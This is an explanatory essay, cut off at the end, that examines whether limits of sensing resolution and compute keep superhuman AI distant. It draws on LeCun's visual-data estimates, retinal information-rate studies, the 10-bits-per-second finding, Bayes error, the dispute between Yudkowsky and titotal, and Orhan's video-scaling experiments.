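# Do sensing resolution and compute requirements limit near-term superhuman AI?

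## What is the argument that sensing and computing limits keep superhuman AI distant?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from recorded data, and the best-known ones learn mostly from text, while people learn from a continuous stream of sight, sound, touch and movement. Some people conclude from this difference that AI with better judgment than people across the board is a long way off. They reason that good intuition grows out of rich sensory experience, and that nobody has the sensors and computers needed to record and process that much experience. The argument depends on several claims about psychology and hardware, and a person can accept some and reject others.

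A small engineering problem shows both limits. Suppose someone connects a low-resolution camera to an Intel 80286, a processor common in personal computers of the 1980s, and wants the machine to catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. Each picture has 320 by 240 pixels (dots) in shades of grey, at one byte per pixel, or 76,800 bytes. The machine needs three pictures so that it can find the ball in each and fit a curve to its path. Moving a picture into memory takes only around a hundredth of a second, but finding the ball takes much longer. A simple image filter does nine multiplications and nine additions for every pixel. At 13 clock cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, that makes 180 cycles per pixel. At 12.5 million cycles a second, one picture takes about 1.1 seconds and three take 3.3 seconds. A gentle throw covers the distance in under a second, so the ball arrives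 before the machine has finished processing the first picture. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction would produce four times as many pixels, and each picture would take more than four seconds.

The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it assumes that the program processes every pixel in the same way. A program that first checks one pixel in sixteen can search a picture in about 0.07 seconds, provided the ball covers more than a few pixels. Once it has found the ball, it can ignore everything outside a small patch. The 3.3 seconds therefore reflected an inefficient method as well as a slow chip. Any estimate of what a machine needs to match human judgement may be too high for the same reason.

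Current machines have overcome the computing problem. In Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot, AgiBot's Expedition A3, traded fast table-tennis shots with the Olympic gold medallist Ding Ning. Sensing is still more of a problem. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the robots at the event had no cameras of their own and relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table. That setup would not work in a stranger's kitchen.

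### Units and terms

Computers store data in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte. A letter of plain English text takes one byte, a long novel about a million, and an hour of high-definition video a few billion. Sensing resolution is how finely a sensor divides what it measures in space (320 by 240 pixels for the ball-catcher's camera), time (30 pictures a second) and intensity (256 shades of grey). Bandwidth is the amount of data a channel carries per second. At that resolution, the camera would send 2.3 million bytes a second, or about two long novels.

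A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The 80286 performed roughly a million simple operations a second. A present-day phone runs at around a trillion FLOP/s, and an AI data-centre chip at around a thousand trillion. "Compute" means the amount of calculation. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses to produce an answer or an action. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Checking one pixel in sixteen is a small example.

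An intuitive judgement is a quick assessment that a person or machine makes by recognising patterns rather than by working through explicit steps. "Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a stated task or range of tasks.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Experts' intuitive judgement comes from rich experience.
2. That experience carries far more data than AI systems receive.
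3. The detail that AI systems miss matters for good judgement.
4. Capturing and processing that detail takes sensors and compute that we lack.
5. Those sensors and that compute will not arrive soon.

If all five premises hold, AI with superhuman judgement is not near. The argument depends on all of them, so someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives the whole argument about a 33 percent chance.

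Research on expertise supports premise 1, up to a point. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house with a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on the flames, and the room was too hot and oddly quiet for a small kitchen fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he had not suspected was there. In Sotala's account, intuition is an automatic comparison of the present situation with stored mental representations of similar ones, and experts often cannot report the reasons behind their judgments.

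The lieutenant in that story relied mainly on his experience of earlier fires and very little on fine sensory detail. A thermometer and a cheap microphone would have registered two of his three cues. Sotala also reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members judge well (livestock judges, test pilots, weather forecasters and chess masters) and badly (clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers). Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback, since a forecaster faces the same task repeatedly and soon learns whether it rained. Sensory bandwidth does not predict which group a profession belongs to, since court judges see and hear defendants in full human resolution, while chess masters judge positions that fit into about 30 bytes.

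"Rich experience" can mean either many varied cases with prompt feedback or many bits per second through the senses. The evidence on expertise is mostly about cases and feedback, but the argument needs the second meaning because premise 2 is a claim about quantities of data. Getting from the first meaning to the second requires a further step.

Premise 2 is supported by a well-known estimate from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which appears in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes by eye as all the text on the internet contains. At the same rate, a forty-year-old expert has taken in about ten times as much, which is the kind of gap premise 2 needs. Even if the estimate is right, it leaves premise 3 open, because extra bytes lead to better judgement only if they hold something that a learner can use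 and cannot get more easily elsewhere. Premise 3 is probably the weakest premise in the argument, at least for judgements about anything other than physical handling.

### Sensing, compute and the range of tasks

Premises 4 and 5 each combine a claim about sensors with a claim about computers, and either claim could be true without the other. On the sensing version of the argument, machines cannot get the right data. This version needs premises 1 to 3 and the sensor halves of premises 4 and 5. It would hold even with unlimited computing power, because a faster processor cannot help a machine catch a ball that the camera is too blurred to show. On the compute version, the data may be available, but there isn't enough computing power to process it. This version needs the compute halves of premises 4 and 5. It doesn't need premises 1 to 3 if there is a direct estimate of how many operations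 human-level judgement takes and that estimate exceeds what hardware will supply.

How much each version has to prove depends on what "superhuman" covers.

| Forecast | What the sensing version must show | What the compute version must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not soon be superhuman at any expert judgement | Missing sensory detail is decisive for every such judgement | Every such judgement needs more compute than will soon exist |
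| AI will not soon be superhuman at all mental work | Missing detail is decisive for at least one kind of mental work | At least one kind of mental work needs more compute than will soon exist |
| AI will not soon be superhuman at everything, including physical work | Missing detail is decisive for at least one skill of any kind | At least one skill of any kind needs more compute than will soon exist |

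The forecast about "any expert judgement" is already false. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale, on which a superhuman system outperforms every human. The scale's examples of narrow superhuman systems include the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero, whose only information about the world is the position of the pieces. The forecast about "everything" is far easier to defend, since a single skill that machines lack is enough to make it true. It is also much less informative, because it would hold even if machines had better judgement than every doctor, engineer and general but could not button a shirt.

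Physical skill is a likely hard case for AI because so much of it is unconscious. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on the different speeds at which intelligence operates, gives the example of the delicate control of force needed to turn a book's page. People do this without noticing, and a written description of it leaves out nearly everything the fingers do.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across a broad range, differ on whether physical skills count. On DeepMind's scale, "general" refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, treats physical ability as something that widens a system's generality but is not required for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) goes further and deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its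 "actuators or sensors". In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers insists that a system that can do all that humans do must do physical work, which he calls the largest economic sector. He mentions stitching sleeves to a T-shirt as a problem that robotics has not solved. A machine that cannot do this falls short of AGI by his standard, but could still qualify under *A Definition of AGI*. People who agree on the facts about robots can therefore still disagree about whether AGI is near.

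*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including perception and the production of movements. It also recommends recording response speed, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time to avoid it, and notes that speed depends partly on hardware. Compute can therefore limit what a system achieves even when its judgement is sound. The 80286, for example, would have calculated the ball's path correctly but three seconds late. The proposed comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so a system could score above 99 percent of the sample on all ten faculties without beating the best expert at anything.

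### What LeCun, Brooks and Dettmers assert

The argument comes mostly from three well-known researchers. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that training on text alone will not produce human-like AI, which also needs sensory input. Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, says that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands from video, because nobody has the technology to capture, store and replay touch. Dettmers says that the physical limits of chips leave one or two more years of gains from scaling (larger models with more data and compute), and that data from the physical world costs too much to collect.

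None of them defends the whole argument. Dettmers argues about the cost of computation and physical data, and has no theory of intuition. Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and other machines, makes a claim about hands. He grants that learning from large data sets succeeded spectacularly for speech, images and language, and that language models succeeded without the grounding in real-world experience that researchers had expected them to need. He therefore comes close to denying premise 3 for language.

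LeCun's views may count against the argument that superhuman judgement must wait for finer sensory detail, even though he holds that children learn how the physical world works by watching it and that a model trained on text misses most of this. His proposed remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), discards most of the detail. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, discusses the method. An ordinary video model tries to predict the next frame pixel by pixel. A JEPA model learns a compressed description of the scene and predicts how that description will change, and during training it drops whatever it cannot predict. Similarly, a person who knocks over a bottle expects it to fall and perhaps splash, but does not try to foresee each droplet. LeCun considers discarding useless detail fundamental to intelligence, which is hard to reconcile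 with the premise that superhuman judgement needs more of it. He would train his models on images, video, audio and scientific measurements, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Ordinary cameras and microphones already record much of this data.

LeCun and Brooks also explain the lack of capable household robots differently. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, LeCun blames the AI's limited intelligence rather than the robotics, whereas Brooks considers the missing sense of touch central. Both may be partly right, but anyone who combines their arguments has to decide whether a better learning method could produce such robots with today's sensors. If it could, the sensor half of premise 4 fails.

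The three also mean different things by "soon". Brooks puts the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. Dettmers wrote in December 2025, so his one or two years of further scaling end by about December 2027. LeCun said at Brown University in April 2026 that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it.

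LeCun told Manyika that there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains. He expects a delay because it will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, which he thinks scaling up existing methods will not replace. Someone who accepts this view could expect a long wait even while rejecting every premise about sensors and chips.

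## How much information do human senses deliver, and how much do people use?

The main support for premise 2 (that human experience carries far more data than AI systems receive) is LeCun's comparison of the data a young child takes in through the eyes with the text of the internet. He calculates the amounts by multiplying a few round numbers, some of which he has since changed. His original numbers gave the child fifty times as much data as AI systems, while his current ones give the two about the same amount.

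### LeCun's calculation

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each optic nerve, the cable that runs from an eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. If every fibre carries one byte a second, the two nerves together deliver:

57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The Next Web reports LeCun's estimate that all the text on the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. He gives only a rough figure for the eyes, putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take" in remarks that appear in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

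Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an earlier version of LeCun's calculation line by line. In that version, each fibre carried 10 bytes a second, so the child's total came to about 10¹⁵ bytes. LeCun compared this with 10¹³ tokens of text. A token, the unit a language model processes, averages about three quarters of an English word. At two bytes per token, the text came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models.

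The estimated rate for the eyes has since fallen tenfold and the amount of text has risen fivefold, which together cancel the factor of 50. The reading times suggest that the increase in text has two sources. The earlier version gave 170,000 years for a person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. At the same pace, 400,000 years covers about 2.3 × 10¹³ tokens, a little more than double the earlier number. The rest of the increase, roughly half, comes from correcting the number of bytes per token from two to just over four. Four is more accurate because three quarters of an English word plus its space is between four and five characters.

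Training sets have reached LeCun's figure for the whole internet. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 family of open-weight models, on about 36 trillion tokens, or around 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, some of it text generated by other models. The leading models also learn from images and video, but their makers rarely publish the amounts. Meta did for V-JEPA 2, which it released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube stream at roughly 8 million bits, or a million bytes, a second. A million hours at that quality would hold 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 30 times the child's total. V-JEPA 2 took in fewer bytes because it used much smaller pictures, but the supply of video does not prevent models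 from training on more. LeCun noted in his earlier version that people upload 16,000 hours to YouTube about every 30 minutes.

The comparison therefore shows a limit of text. It supports premise 2 only for systems that learn from text alone, or for experience that video doesn't capture, such as touch or the results of the child's own actions.

### From the eye to the brain

LeCun's old and new rates both have some basis in neuroscience. The old rate corresponds to the most that an optic nerve could carry, and the new rate to the amount that it probably does carry.

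Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how much information can be transmitted by one cone, the type of photoreceptor (light-sensitive cell) that provides nearly all daylight vision. A cone responds to light with a voltage that varies over about 100 millivolts. Random fluctuations blur the voltage by about 1 millivolt, so the cell can signal around 100 distinguishable levels, or nearly 7 bits. The voltage can follow changes of up to about 20 cycles a second, which allows 40 independent values a second, or about 270 bits a second. This estimate is plausible because *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* gives rates between about 200 and 1,000 bits a second for the photoreceptors of different fly species. With 6 million cones, one human eye has a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits a second.

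Very little of this reaches the brain. Other cells in the retina combine the cones' signals and pass the result to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells send brief electrical pulses called spikes, each carrying about 2 bits. Strong stimulation can drive the cells at an average of 50 spikes a second, so each fibre can carry 100 bits a second and the whole nerve 100 million. The rate per fibre equals 12.5 bytes a second, close to the 10 in LeCun's earlier version. However, Zheng and Meister present this as an upper limit and note that neurons seldom work at capacity.

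Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the signals that ganglion cells send during ordinary viewing. They projected short films of natural scenes onto guinea pig retinas and used an electrode array to record the spikes of many individual cells at once. The films imitated the motion caused by the eye's jumps from point to point, its tiny movements while its gaze is fixed, the animal's movement through the scene, and moving objects.

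The researchers showed each film, which lasted 20 to 27 seconds, 60 to 100 times to separate signal from noise. If a cell fires in the same pattern at the same moment of every showing, the pattern is a response to the film. Differences between showings are noise. The researchers measured both with entropy, which expresses unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. They divided time into 5-millisecond steps, calculated the entropy of a cell's firing patterns over the whole film, and subtracted the entropy of its patterns at a fixed moment across showings. The difference was the information that the cell transmitted about the film.

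The seven cell types averaged from 6 to 13 bits a second per cell. Koch and colleagues then multiplied each type's rate by its estimated number of cells. The fastest type, for example, has about 6,000 cells at 13 bits a second each, so it contributes 78,000 bits a second. They assumed 9 bits a second for the roughly 30 percent of fibres that belonged to unclassified types. The total for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 fibres was 875,000 bits a second, or 8.75 bits a second per fibre. This is slightly more than the one byte a second per fibre in LeCun's current version. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, which gives 8.75 million bits a second for each eye, a rate Koch and colleagues compare to an Ethernet connection.

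The scaling assumes that the average human fibre carries as much information as the average guinea pig fibre. The total also treats every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene and so send some of the same information. The rate per cell also depends on conditions. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists guinea pig cells at 13 and 21 bits a second, and rabbit cells at only 2 to 3 when responding to flashes of light, a much poorer stimulus than a natural scene. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) found in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* that brighter surroundings make ganglion cells fire more and convey more information. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a reason to doubt that rates from isolated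 tissue apply to a living, awake animal. If the human average were between 2 and 21 bits a second per fibre, one nerve would carry between 2 and 21 million bits a second. LeCun's new figure is in the middle of that range, and his old one is well above it.

### Ten bits per second

People act on much less information than the optic nerve delivers. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of human performance from most of a century of research and estimated that people act on about 10 bits a second.

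They calculate the information in a person's actions over the next second as I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the entropy, or an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once the observer knows the task and its context. This remaining entropy is noise, and it is zero for a flawless performance. The task determines which differences count as different actions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist, who changes the text by pressing another key but not by pressing the same key a little harder or blinking.

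An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one of them takes 10 yes-or-no answers.

The rate is also low when people only have to take information in, so slow fingers do not explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before making any moves. Since the cube has around 2⁶⁵ arrangements, he took in about 65 bits, at nearly 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Other tasks in the survey range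 from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising drawings of objects. Ten bits a second is therefore a typical order of magnitude, and some activities exceed it several times over.

Zheng and Meister call the ratio of the information the senses gather to the information behaviour uses the "sifting number", and estimate it at about 100 million. They argue that people see fine detail only within a few degrees of the point they are looking at and fill in the rest of the scene by moving their eyes, so the impression of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail is not evidence against this estimate.

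Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) similarly argues that the classic laboratory tasks in which people move a hand quickly between targets underestimate what the whole motor system can do, because they involve a small part of a body with 640 muscles.

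Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, has estimated the missing part at about 465 bits a second. That is the information needed to describe a person's posture ten times a second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions. The calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment. Real joints move smoothly and in coordination, which lowers the figure, but they can also take many more than ten positions, which raises it. Sauerbrei's objection seems right for physical skill, because staying upright is a task, and small ankle corrections matter to it just as keystrokes matter to typing. Zheng and Meister concede that their survey leaves out activities such as dancing, where nobody has a clear criterion for a correct performance.

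The estimate also does not prove that people learn from very little data. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. This assumes that people learn almost nothing from what they could not report. To support that assumption, Zheng and Meister cite experiments on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to edges with a range of about 40 degrees instead of the normal 180, and learning that range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the range of angles in a scene is unusually simple to learn, and learning to tell thousands of faces apart may take much more information.

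A system with a low output rate can still need a lot of input to learn, as another of their examples shows. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, reducing about 1.2 million bits of image to a 10-bit answer. It learned to do this from about a million photographs.

### A four-year-old's input at each stage

The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 waking hours. It includes one low estimate for all the senses together, 474,000 bits a second, from the essay *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023). Its author calls the exercise "pretty pie in the sky".

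| Where one measures | Basis | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of both eyes, at capacity | Zheng and Meister | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes | 230 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, at capacity | Zheng and Meister | 200 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 14 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes | Koch and colleagues, scaled to humans | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.3 times as much |
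| All senses, low estimate | *On the efficiency of human intelligence* | 474,000 | 3.4 × 10¹² bytes | about a thirtieth |
| Posture of 14 joint groups | Paradromics | 465 | 3.3 × 10⁹ bytes | about a thirty-thousandth |
| Behaviour in a task | Zheng and Meister | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes | less than a millionth |

The highest total is 320 million times the lowest. Even the lowest is probably too high for a real child, because a four-year-old would have to perform like an expert typist at every waking moment to reach it.

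Because these estimates vary so widely, people can support almost any conclusion by choosing where to measure. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* measures data at the sensory receptors and estimates a total of about 159 petabytes (1.59 × 10¹⁷ bytes) over 30 years, nearly all of it from sight. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* uses its low rate to argue that a three-year-old has very likely trained on as much data as Llama 65B, Meta's 2023 language model.

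For premise 2, the count at the cones is too high, because the brain receives only what the optic nerve carries from the eye, and detail that the retina discards cannot improve anyone's judgement. The behavioural count is too low, because it leaves out whatever people learn without acting on it. The amount that a human learner uses must be somewhere between the optic nerve's total and the behavioural one, which differ by a factor of nearly two million.

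The optic nerve's data rate is also modest for present hardware, at about that of a high-quality YouTube stream. A child can turn the small, sharp part of their vision toward whatever is interesting, but a fixed camera must capture the whole scene sharply to offer a learner the same choices, so it has to record more than the nerve carries. A camera that can turn and zoom avoids recording most of this extra data.

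### Raw bytes, compressed bytes and useful information

Another problem with counting bytes is that the count does not measure how much there is to learn from the data. Suppose a video has a single pixel, either black or white, which keeps its colour 90 percent of the time from one frame to the next. At one bit per frame, a thousand frames take 1,000 bits to store. Since the next frame is usually the same as the last, a good compression program needs only about 0.47 bits per frame, or 470 bits in all. A learner who watches the video can discover only one general fact, the 90 percent rule, which takes a handful of bits to write down. If each frame were black or white with equal chance, the file would not compress at all, and the learner would have nothing to discover.

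The task determines whether any of this is useful. A person needs the rule and the current colour to guess the next frame, but not to decide whether to cross a road.

Real video also compresses well, on a much larger scale. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second is about 1.5 billion bits a second, close to the capacity of one eye's cones. YouTube sends it at around 8 million bits a second, a nearly 200-fold reduction, and most viewers do not mind. Text shrinks by much less. Each one-byte character carries about 1 bit of information, so ideal compression would shrink 10¹⁴ bytes of text about eightfold, to 1.25 × 10¹³ bytes.

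This affects LeCun's comparison. Koch and colleagues had already subtracted noise and much of the repetition within each fibre's signal, so their rate should be compared with compressed text. On that basis, the child receives about ten times as much information as the internet's text contains. Accounting for the overlap between neighbouring fibres would reduce that ratio by an amount they didn't calculate. LeCun's current version, which treats the two quantities as about equal, could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

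Most of what a child sees is repetitive, which could be a reason to count the bytes for less. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but considers this an advantage for self-supervised learning, in which a program hides part of its data, predicts the hidden part from the rest, and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. This requires no human labeling, but it works only if the visible part contains some information about the hidden part. Redundancy is that shared information. For example, a film of a ball rolling behind a sofa is redundant because the ball's earlier motion roughly predicts when it will come out the other side, and a program that learns to make this prediction has learned something about objects.

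He has a good point, but it weakens the argument from quantity. Redundancy makes a regularity learnable, and it also means that the same regularity recurs many times. A person learns much less from seeing the ten-thousandth rolling ball than from the first, though both add the same number of bytes. A total of 10¹⁴ bytes could therefore contain a vast number of different lessons or a fairly small number with many examples of each.

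The amount of language that children hear gives LeCun better support. The psychologist Frank (2023) estimates that children hear at least about 6 million words by the age of five, which is some 36 million bytes of text, and observes that even a child who hears this little can reason about unfamiliar tasks, such as the rules of a new board game. Language models trained on similar amounts of text could at best produce incoherent strings of words. Something other than the quantity of language must explain the difference. It could be the visual data that LeCun counts, what children inherit, or a more efficient way of learning. People blind from birth help distinguish these explanations because they receive none of that visual data.

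## How much sensory detail does a learner need?

People blind from birth lack nearly all the data that LeCun counts, so their abilities can show how much a learner needs it. Information theory and statistics help interpret that evidence because they describe how much any observer, however clever, can learn from a given input.

### What a perfect judge could do

By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing cannot add information about the world to a sensor's reading. If W is the state of the world, S is the reading, and Z is whatever a person or program works out from S alone, then:

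I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; S)

I(W; S) is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about W. Processing S can't increase that number. When a program sharpens a blurred photograph, the detail it adds comes from other photographs it has learned from, and is sometimes wrong.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any judge can reach from given inputs, achieved by knowing all the odds and always picking the likelier answer. Suppose a grower has 100 melons, half of them ripe, and a camera that reports only whether each rind is yellow or green. Forty of the 50 ripe melons are yellow, and so are 10 of the 50 unripe ones. The best rule is to call the yellow melons ripe and the green ones unripe, which gets 20 wrong. A superintelligence with the same camera would do no better, because the colour reading removes only about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about each melon.

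Suppose the grower buys a camera that shows every pore in the rind, so that each reading grows from 1 bit to 10 million. If the pores have nothing to do with ripeness, the Bayes error is still 20 percent. Pressing the end of the melon with a thumb adds only one bit, soft or firm, but if 45 of the ripe melons are soft and only 5 of the unripe ones are, the Bayes error falls to 10 percent.

Human experts also make mistakes, which affects premise 3 (that the detail AI systems miss matters for good judgement). Suppose a machine with only the first camera makes at least 20 mistakes in 100. It cannot match a grader who uses both eyes and thumb if that grader makes 15, but it can do better if the grader makes 25, even though it senses less. Missing detail therefore rules out superhuman judgement only where it keeps the machine's Bayes error above the error rate of the best experts.

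The Bayes error also assumes a judge who already knows the odds, but a learner has to estimate them from examples. After 100 ripe melons, an estimate of the share of ripe melons that are yellow is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and after 400, by about 2. A sharper picture of each melon would not improve the estimate. The learner needs more examples, as the research on expertise would suggest.

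Prior knowledge is also an input. A grader who knows that the field was harvested late is more likely to grade the crop correctly than one who doesn't. A well-known dispute about superintelligence depends largely on how much a mind knows before it observes anything.

### Three frames of a falling apple

AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an extreme claim about how little data a learner needs. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would need only three frames of a falling apple to come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis. He added that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

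In the story, humanity receives pictures from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit a second. Each picture contains about 4.2 million bits, and the pictures arrive ten years apart. The people have an average IQ of 140, and within a few pictures they work out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently.

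He accepts that information theory sets limits. He writes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit with no correlation to a quantity reveals nothing about it. But he argues that these limits are very generous. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits, and a single frame from the ball-catcher's camera in the first section has 614,400. Three frames would be plenty if only the number of bits mattered.

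The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other. But two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. The force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. The video also fits simpler explanations, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship.

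More footage would help less and less, because once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More pixels may not help either. titotal notes that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room records no more information than a Game Boy camera would. He also says that the apple and the grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

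Yudkowsky could be making a weaker claim, since he says only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely candidate than Newton's theory. That may be true, but the frames of the apple would contribute little, because a mind that could list every short set of equations would have Einstein's on the list before it saw any frames. If he means that the frames would give the superintelligence good reason to believe general relativity, titotal's objections seem decisive.

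One piece of evidence for general relativity was a drift in Mercury's orbit that differed from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Another was the bending of starlight near the sun by about a twentieth of that angle. The measurements would fit on a few pages, but they required telescopes far more precise than a webcam. Sensing resolution can therefore be decisive even when there is little data. This doesn't support the argument that machines will lag behind people, because no human eye could have made those measurements either, and a machine can use the output of the same telescopes.

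*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, raises a different objection, that a mind starting from nothing could not quickly discover gravity from three frames even if they contained enough information to do so. Each inference builds on earlier ones, just as a child has to learn to multiply before learning to take powers. The author also accepts that there is a "maximum inference" that anyone could draw from given data. If someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can do better than a 50-50 guess about the third.

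The essay is right that having information is different from being able to work out what follows from it. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed to find the answer, but trying every route through 200 cities would take longer than the universe has existed. The example is weaker than it looks, because better methods avoid most of that work. In 2006, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

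The author concludes that training an AI system from scratch will always take a lot of data and time, but strongly believes that superintelligence is possible. A trained system stores the patterns it has found and reuses them, so it can judge a new case from very little input. One reader objected that AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, taught itself to play better than anyone. It learned from games it played against itself, which takes a great deal of compute. Where the rules are known, compute can therefore replace data from the world. For such tasks, the argument that superhuman AI is distant can rest only on compute requirements.

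Yudkowsky thinks that a mind needs very little data, and his critics think that it needs suitable data and a lot of prior learning. Neither view supports the claim that sensing resolution limits near-term superhuman AI. Experiments are needed to find out where real learners fall between these views.

### More video, larger models and sharper pictures

The first estimates for machines that learn from human-like video were discouraging. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) trained two kinds of self-supervised program on 1,301 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras, with some films. He tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after showing them 13 labelled photographs per category. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's top five guesses. Two trained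 people had scored 88 and 95 percent under similar conditions, so Orhan took 90 percent as human level.

His programs scored about 43 percent. He also trained them on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, plotted their scores against the logarithm of the number of hours, and extended each program's line to 90 percent. One line reached 90 percent at about 900,000 years of video and the other at 1.4 billion years. When he doubled the number of labelled photographs, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. The size of these changes is a reason to distrust such long extrapolations, though all four estimates were far longer than a human life.

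Orhan had changed only the amount of video. The pictures were always 224 by 224 pixels, and the models were small. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, varied the model size and resolution as well. He trained 78 models with between 22 million and 633 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 4,971 hours of video, at resolutions up to 476 by 476 pixels. Each model learned by filling in pictures in which the program had hidden 80 percent of the patches. He then fitted the results to a formula:

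accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

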